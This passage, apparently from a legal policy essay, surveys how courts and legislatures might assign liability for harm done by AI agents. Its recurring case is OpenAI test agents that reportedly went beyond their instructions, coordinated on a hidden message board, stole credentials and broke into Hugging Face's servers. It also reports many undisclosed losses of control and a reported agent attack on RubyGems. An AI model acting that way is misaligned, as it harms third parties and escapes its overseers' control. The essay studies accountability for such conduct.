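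Strictly speaking, though, software cannot be an agent in this sense, because an agent in law is a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes them duties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticises legal scholars for applying a "duck test", on which software that looks and acts like an agent must be one. The paper also cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who concluded that the mechanisms of agency law have no simple equivalents for AI agents. For example, you cannot dock an AI agent's pay or sue it for disloyalty. A court can still apply the rule about apparent authority, which exists to protect the outsider, but only by analogy.

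American courts do not need the analogy for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act both recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no person reviewed the deal. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that the decision to use the system for transactions supplies the necessary intent. Contract law does not depend on private thoughts even when both parties are human. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer. But these statutes only help people who made a deal with the software. They would not help Hugging Face, which had made no deal with OpenAI's agents, or a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot.

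Vicarious liability is a closer fit for injuries. Employers sometimes have to pay for what employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer had forbidden it. In 1862 an English court held a bus company liable after one of its drivers deliberately blocked a rival's bus. The company had told its drivers not to do this, but he was trying to win passengers for the company. OpenAI's agents likewise broke an instruction while trying to pass OpenAI's test, so by this analogy OpenAI would pay.

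A machine cannot commit a wrong, so a court would have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have acted wrongfully. That is easy to answer when a system breaks into another company's servers, but much harder when a delivery robot misjudges a crowded pavement, because it is unclear whether the court should compare the robot with a careful human courier or with other robots.

### Risky agents without intentions

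Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed a more general approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew.
2. AI programs have no intentions, but they do create risks of harm.
3. If liability required an intention, a company could escape it by giving an employee's work to a program.
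4. The law already has two ways of dealing with actors that lack intentions. It can ascribe intentions to them, or it can judge their conduct by an objective standard, usually reasonableness.
5. Courts should therefore apply such standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI programs.

Defamation law shows why an objective standard matters. In the United States, a politician who sues over a false statement usually has to prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense, and its developer may never have heard of the politician. Under an objective standard, the court would ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from inventing convictions.

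The proposal also suits emergent behaviour fairly well. A claimant would only have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested whether training on insecure code made its model malicious, not that the developer wanted that result. But it is not strict liability, so a developer that tested properly and found nothing would not have to pay damages. Liability then depends on what counts as reasonable in a field whose methods change every few months.

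### Gervais and Nay's framework

Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, are more willing to talk about machine intentions. They argue that courts infer intent from conduct and find it in corporations, which have no minds, so intent in law has never described what goes on in a mind. Courts can convict a company by adding together what several of its employees knew.

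That last practice would matter in a case like OpenAI's. The leaders who dealt with the takeover of the software service in early July did not know about the agents' message board, but other staff had known since May. A court that combined their knowledge would treat the company as having known everything the two groups knew, although no single employee knew it all. This would help with the problem of many hands, but only in a case against the company, because it makes no individual guilty.

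Gervais and Nay think people confuse two questions about AI. The first is status, or whether something is a legal person with rights of its own. The second is attribution, or whose intent and responsibility the law should recognise when something happens. A further layer, governance, covers the practical workings of liability, regulation and insurance. They think attribution can work without legal personhood for AI, as long as responsibility ends with a person or company, and they reject such personhood as a crude measure that would add nothing useful.

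When should a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional? Gervais and Nay propose five factors. In an article on Mondaq, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, define them in a way that makes them fairly easy to apply to the Hugging Face break-in:

- **Autonomy and initiative** is the gap between what a person directed and what the system did. The gap was very wide here, since OpenAI had told each agent to use one specified flaw.
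- **Goal persistence** is whether the system kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles. The agents set up a new message board within a day or so of returning to work.
- **Inducement of reliance** is whether the designers built the system to win people's trust or emotional engagement. This hardly applies, because Hugging Face never relied on the agents.
- **Opacity** is whether anyone, including the system's makers, can explain or reconstruct what it did. The agents left tens of thousands of messages, so investigators could reconstruct a good deal, though only afterwards.
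- **Deployment context** includes whether the setting was high-risk and whether the users were vulnerable. A hacking test without the usual filters was plainly high-risk.

Gervais and Nay also tested persistence by asking an agent to build a working web server with a login system while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. Courts often treat this pattern in a person as evidence of purpose. The result is plausible, but it comes from one fairly ordinary programming task, and it concerns the agent, not the people who set it to work.

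That is also the framework's main weakness. A court that found the OpenAI agents' conduct intentional would still have to decide why their intention should count as OpenAI's. The autonomy factor can support either side, because the further an agent departs from its instructions, the more its behaviour looks like its own choice, and the easier it is for the company to say it could not have expected that behaviour. As Lee and colleagues point out, no court has adopted the five factors as a legal test.

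Gervais and Nay think the "metaphysical denial" that machines can have intentions is misguided, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of it. The two pairs disagree less than this suggests, because Ayres and Balkin also allow courts to ascribe intentions to programs, and both pairs want people and companies to bear the responsibility.

### Three early cases

Courts and tribunals have already had to decide who is responsible for the output of AI systems, in cases involving a chatbot that misled a customer, software that screened job applicants, and a chatbot that a boy used before he died.

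*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the simplest of these cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to book a full-fare flight and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

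The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not merely because the chatbot was its own. That failure was easy to establish because the correct policy was on the airline's website. The ruling came in a small claim and does not bind other courts.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the traditional job of screening and rejecting applicants. The court did not have to decide whether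 software can be an agent, because the agent in this theory was the company.

Mobley's remaining claims were easier to bring than most because they alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

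*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a much graver harm. After her 14-year-old son killed himself, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities. American courts have traditionally treated software as a service or as information, which has largely kept strict product liability from applying to it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed several of Garcia's claims to proceed. These included claims that the app was a defective product, but only to the extent that they concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. According to Lee and colleagues, the surviving claims rested on allegations about the product's design, its humanlike features, what harm was foreseeable, and what each defendant had done.

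The judge ruled only on whether Garcia would have a case if her allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the allegations were true.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has since written the central claim of this view into law. Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026, half a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

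Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot, a delivery robot and OpenAI's agents.

Under clause (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the example of the café's robot, the rule would apply to the manufacturer, the café, and any firm that had retrained the robot's software.

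Clause (c) preserves the defendant's other arguments, including three that matter a great deal in practice:

- **Causation.** The café may show that a passing cyclist, and not the robot, knocked the pedestrian over.
- **Foreseeability.** It may show that nobody could have expected the robot to swerve.
- **Comparative fault.** It may show that other people were partly to blame, such as a manufacturer that had ignored complaints, so that the court can divide responsibility among them.

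The April 2025 version of the bill lacked clause (c). *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, reports that two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that a court might read that version as excluding any evidence on these three subjects. The committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in reply. Lawmakers later added the three subjects to the bill.

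The committee also knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence that clause (b) abolishes. Air Canada had tried a similar defence and lost. The law therefore mainly prevents a future problem, and one group that supported the bill accepted that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

In effect, a defendant in California can no longer argue that nobody chose the AI's behaviour, but can still argue that nobody could have expected it, and may use much of the same evidence to do so. For example, a developer might call an expert to testify that its agent invented a plan no engineer had imagined. The judge would have to exclude this testimony if it were offered to show that the agent acted alone, but could admit it to show that the harm was unforeseeable.

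### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face was the obvious company to sue OpenAI, but it indicated that it would not. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. The suits have come instead from a nonprofit and two state attorneys general, and Florida's suit began before the break-in.

| Plaintiff | Main claims | Remedies sought | Latest reported step |
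|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Unlawful and unfair business practices, based largely on California's computer crime law | Orders against unauthorised access and unfair practices; legal fees; no damages | Filed in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 |
| Florida's attorney general | Deceptive and unfair trade practices in selling ChatGPT | Damages; limits on ChatGPT; a temporary ban on developing new models without independent safeguards and approval | Filed on 1 June 2026; requested the temporary ban on 28 September |
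| California's attorney general | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Ordered safeguards; surrender of profits; penalties of $2,500 per violation | Filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026; no ruling by the next day |

LASST's suit comes closest to testing attribution. Politico reported that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue because Hugging Face had not. California's computer crime law forbids people from knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how LASST uses section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the agents did the hacking.

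But ruling out that reply does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knew what they were doing and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST's case is strong if the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's, since some of the agents wrote that the plan was hacking. Otherwise, LASST needs evidence that staff knew or were willfully blind, and none of them seem to have connected the agents with Hugging Face before 20 July.

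LASST must also show that it lost something itself, although, as far as it knows, OpenAI's agents never hacked it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI may reply that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work. So far the company has said publicly only that the incident was serious and the suit is "completely without merit".

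Florida's suit mainly accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing its dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The state first raised the break-in in its September motion, as an example of OpenAI's agents going rogue (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

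OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the state's request but no decision on it.

California's suit largely avoids the question of whose act the break-in was, because the state accuses OpenAI itself of misconduct. It alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safety. The attorney general's office said this made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues recommended this focus on the company's decisions.

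The state also wants the court to look beyond one incident. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases. The larger number matters for the nuisance claim because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and an attack on a single company does not obviously do so. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing does society too little good to justify the danger to companies, government bodies and people online. Treating a company's research methods as a public nuisance would extend nuisance law considerably, though the attorney general's office insists that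 only the technology is new.

OpenAI responded that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak defence because a company and its competitors can be careless in the same way, although common practice is some evidence of what is reasonable. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI also denied stonewalling the state's investigation and said it had found no other incident as severe.

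### Naming a defendant and proving a claim

Critics can accept this view's account of attribution and still think the law inadequate. Victims who know whom to sue also have to prove carelessness, a defect, knowledge or whatever else their claim requires, which may be the hardest part when nobody planned the behaviour. Moffatt only had to show that two statements by the same airline conflicted. A victim of a misaligned agent might need the developer's training records and experts to interpret them, and the experts' fees could exceed the damages.

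Defendants may also deny that existing law covers the claim at all. Victims of a shooting at Florida State University in 2025 and their families have sued OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and is not defective (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). More than a year earlier, the judge in *Garcia* had allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed, but one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court again in November to dismiss them, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

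Defenders of existing law reply that courts have always adapted the law one case at a time. Within about 15 months, a tribunal applied the law of misrepresentation to a chatbot, one federal court applied agency law to a supplier of hiring software, and another applied product liability to an app, all without needing a theory of machine minds. A legislature writing detailed rules in 2024 would have been thinking mostly about chatbots, whereas a judge in 2026 can consider what a swarm of agents actually did.

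Lawsuits can also help victims get the proof they lack. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's suit might produce a fuller account of the break-in through discovery, the stage when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. This would make Kiener's idea of answerability partly enforceable. OpenAI has never explained why its on-call staff advised against stopping the evaluation on 27 June, and a court could require an explanation under oath.

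This reply depends on courts deciding cases. *Garcia* settled before trial, and Myrow notes that California's case could end the same way. A settlement may compensate the victim, but it leaves the next judge with no decision to follow. The Organization for Social Media Safety, a sponsor of AB 316, told lawmakers that the public could not "afford to wait decades for litigation to unfold". Its immediate worry was the defence that the machine acted alone. California has now abolished that defence, but arguments about foreseeability and defect could take just as long to resolve.

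## The view that new liability rules are needed

Reformers mostly object to what existing law makes victims prove. If the developer and the deployer both took reasonable care and their agent still caused harm, nobody was negligent, and the victim bears the loss. *Acting with AI* (2026) says that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might not make anyone pay (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026)).

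People who want new liability rules worry about cases like the attack on RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code. In May 2026, somebody flooded it with hundreds of packages, and it had to stop accepting new users for a time. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI says it is investigating. Even if the researchers are right, American hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which OpenAI's staff may have lacked. A negligence claim would depend on which precautions were reasonable in May, before most people had heard of agents doing this. If such claims failed, the registry would bear the losses, although it could do even less than OpenAI to prevent the attack.

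### The case for strict liability

The simplest remedy is to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. American courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, sets two requirements:

1. The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
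2. The activity is not a matter of common usage.

Training the most powerful models easily meets the second requirement, because only a handful of companies do it. It is less clear whether training meets the first. Nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe, but most of the harm so far has been to data, money and working time, not to people's bodies. Using an agent seems to fail the second requirement, because millions of people do it. A court would be unlikely to call a café's delivery robot abnormally dangerous.

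The main argument for strict liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release, a point made in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Negligence does this too, but less completely. Suppose a developer's engineers know of a $2 million test that would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but no competitor runs it and no judge has heard of it. Under negligence, the developer can probably skip the test and pay nothing. Under strict liability, skipping it would save the developer $2 million, but the developer could expect to pay $5 million in damages. This difference matters a great deal for emergent behaviour, because the people most likely to know how to find it work for the developer.

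The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Under this rule, a company that runs 1,000 delivery robots with reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. If it had to pay for them, it might keep its robots off the busiest streets.

Supporters of new liability rules can still think well of existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law was flexible enough to handle new technology, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

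### Dogs, foxes and wolves

The law on animals is another precedent, because animals act on their own and cannot pay for the damage they cause. Someone who keeps a wolf is strictly liable if it bites a visitor. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they had reason to know that this dog was unusually dangerous, so owners were often not strictly liable for a first bite. California and a number of other states have removed this requirement for dog bites by statute.

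The "one free bite" rule, which excuses a dog's owner the first time it bites someone, would be a poor rule for AI, because emergent behaviour is often new and one incident may affect thousands of people. Even this rule might not have protected OpenAI in July 2026, because its agents had already broken out of their limits several times, although those earlier incidents had harmed only OpenAI itself.

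Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, have developed the comparison into a scheme that classifies AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are. "Domesticated" means closely tied to a person or organisation that controls the system and can answer for it. The table draws on Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* and Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

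| Class | Danger | Owner | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Clear | Air Canada's chatbot | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Clear | Software that decides which emergency patients to treat first | The owner is liable and faces closer regulation |
| Fox | Low | None | An open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered | Mostly tolerated, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
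| Wolf | High | None | A network of agents that earn money and create more agents | Regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

Weinstock thinks agents might delegate work through thousands of layers until nobody can connect the result to a person, or keep running after their owners have forgotten them. He suggests giving agents digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and list what they are allowed to do. A bank's website could then block an agent without a tag, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also suggests using industry-funded insurance pools or public funds to compensate the victims of agents that nobody can trace.

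The scheme's weakness is that "domesticated" covers both having an owner and being under control. OpenAI's agents had an obvious owner but were not under its control. For liability purposes they were badly trained pit bulls, although Harvard Magazine presents their attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. Tags would also do little against agents that steal credentials, as these did, because an agent could steal a tag too. Reformers and their opponents disagree about whether the owner of a pit bull should pay even after taking every precaution, and the scheme does not settle that question.

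### A model law for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, does settle this, but only for very large disasters. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, substantially injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

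The bill would stop developers from arguing that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California's law forbids only the argument about autonomy. For models that anyone can download, however, the bill would make developers liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

Deployers and users would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill would cancel any contract that makes a customer cover the developer's liability under the bill. This addresses a real problem, since Dickinson Wright reports that the new commercial terms of one of the biggest AI providers make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

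The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below these thresholds, so the bill would not have helped the company. For smaller harms, the institute has written another model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), which treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model. It would be strange for a developer to escape strict liability because the deaths its model caused fell just short of a threshold. Thresholds like these make sense only if ordinary law works reasonably well below them, and reformers generally doubt that it does.

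### Damages for near misses

Even strict liability fails if the harm is too large. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for a loss of $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the second half. The worst catastrophes might also leave no courts to hear a claim. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to the victim's compensation so that the developer pays for that risk too. Courts could do this even if the developer had not been malicious or reckless.

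Suppose that each time a developer deploys a certain kind of system, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion loss that it could never pay. The expected loss is $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million per deployment. Suppose also that 1 deployment in 10 leads to a near miss, a small accident with the same underlying cause. To make the developer bear the whole expected loss, a court has to charge:

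$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion for each near miss

The developer then expects to pay $100 million per deployment, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe. A safety measure that halved the odds of both the near miss and the catastrophe would save it $50 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much.

The incentive fails if the developer can prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A patch that stopped only the small accidents would also save the developer money, but the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would remain. Weil therefore wants courts to consider how much precautions against small accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

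Estimating the odds is harder still. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the right charge is $100 million, not $1 billion, and courts have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate that chance. American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual damages would be constitutional. If the near miss had done $5 million of harm, Weil's $1 billion award would be 200 times the actual damages.

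The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of near miss that Weil has in mind, but somebody has to sue, and Hugging Face indicated that it would not. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to keep near misses quiet. Even without the prospect of such awards, OpenAI reportedly disclosed only a minority of its losses of control to the public. Weil's proposal would work much better alongside a duty to report incidents.

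### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union already makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends this to software and makes defects easier to prove. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

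Software, including AI systems, is now a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An AI developer therefore counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Under the directive, the claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about learning machines.

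Several rules help claimants who cannot see inside a complicated system:

- **Disclosure.** If the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
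- **Presumed causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and it also has some defences. For example, it can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. This defence fails if the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

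Another defence is more important for emergent behaviour. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may exclude this defence. The test is the general state of knowledge, not what the company itself knew. A developer whose model began behaving maliciously after training on insecure code could try this defence if it had sold the model before Betley and colleagues published their findings. But the claimant could reply that researchers could have found the problem by asking the model some ordinary questions, which required no new science. The developer also has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as the product remains under its control, which may be years for an AI model.

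The directive is much more restrictive about who may claim and for what. Only individuals and those who take over their claims, such as insurers, can seek compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless they used it for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

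Hugging Face would therefore get no compensation under the directive, even if the break-in had happened in 2027, because it is a company and its losses were professional. The research model that carried out most of the attack had also never been on the market. The executive in Matthias's example, who misses a meeting because of a lift that learns, would get no compensation either.

A pedestrian whose wrist was broken by the café's robot would have a much stronger claim. If the robot swerved into her for no apparent reason, she could argue that it had obviously malfunctioned, and the manufacturer would have to prove otherwise. The café would not normally be liable under the directive, so a claim against it would depend on national law.

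### The directive that Europe abandoned

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to cover many of the remaining cases. It would have helped people and companies who had to prove fault when suing over harm involving AI. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

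The claimant would still have had to establish fault, so this was not strict liability. But it could have helped someone whom an AI system had unfairly rejected for a job, and it covered deployers as well as developers.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Critics had complained that the proposal overlapped with the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The overlap was partial, and claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend largely on national fault rules, which differ from country to country.

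### Bills in the US Congress

Two of the several liability proposals before Congress responded directly to the incidents of summer 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

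| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Hacking | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Developers | Liable if they fail to provide reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack | Liable even if they took reasonable care |
| Operators | Liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking | The reported provisions concern developers |
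| Penalties | Criminal and civil; federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop the conduct | Damages |
| Status | Announced on 1 October 2026; not yet law on 9 November | Discussion draft, released on 7 October 2026 |

Hawley has said that his bill targets companies that design agents recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). But a developer that lacks reasonable safeguards against a danger it had reason to know about is negligent, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Negligence would be quite a low standard for a crime, and Murphy has talked about prison time for the heads of AI companies. The rule for operators is stranger, because it seems to depend on whether the agent behaved recklessly. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would help in applying that rule.

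Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The case would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the missing monitors would have been strong evidence that they were not. Under Trahan's draft, Hugging Face would not even have needed to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable. The draft therefore does more for victims of emergent behaviour, but it is further from becoming law because it is still a discussion draft.

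Two earlier proposals would apply product liability to AI more generally. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would allow claims against developers for defective design, missing warnings and broken promises, as well as strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. The act would govern any lawsuit filed after it became law, even for earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

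Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would also let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", claimants would not have to show that a safer one existed (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026)).

Other politicians want developers to face less liability. The federal framework that The Fulcrum describes recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability and not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed giving developers immunity when licensed professionals use their products, provided the developers publish key information about their models (PYMNTS). Her proposal makes some sense if a doctor can check the AI's advice, but less for an agent that acts before anyone has read its plan.

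### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most countries must carry insurance so that their victims get paid. Some reformers want AI developers to carry it too, and the usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. In 2024 the operator of each large reactor had to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would decide how to handle any further losses.

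Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that AI developers should have a similar arrangement for catastrophes, with strict but limited liability. A shared pool would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. It would also pay victims if the company that caused the accident went bankrupt, which strict liability alone cannot do.

Legal and technology experts discussed the idea at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026. They pointed out that AI risks would be difficult to price because the technology changes so fast, and that different companies' systems may share the same vulnerabilities (Keith, *Panel* (2026)). Shared vulnerabilities are the worse problem. Insurers can cover house fires because only a small share of houses burn at the same time, but one flaw could affect several companies' agents at once.

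The nuclear model partly avoids the pricing problem, because operators pay for the upper layer only after an accident. But it would still require companies to have enough money left to contribute. If ten developers each promised $5 billion, the pool would cover only half of the $100 billion loss in Weil's example. The limit on liability would also weaken the incentive Weil wants to create, since the developers would again pay nothing for losses beyond $50 billion. Insurance is therefore better at paying for moderately large accidents than at preventing enormous ones, unless insurers require safety measures before selling a policy.

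### Electronic persons

If the problem is that a machine cannot be liable, one solution is to change the law so that it can be. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The idea had a precedent in companies, which are legal persons even though they have no feelings.

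Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied the same year, in *Of, for, and by the people*, that electronic persons would shield the humans behind them from liability. If the café's robot were a legal person whose only property was its own damaged body, worth $3,000, the pedestrian could sue it and win, but she could not recover more than $3,000. The café and the manufacturer might both argue that the robot was the right party to sue. A court also could not deter the robot from being careless. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

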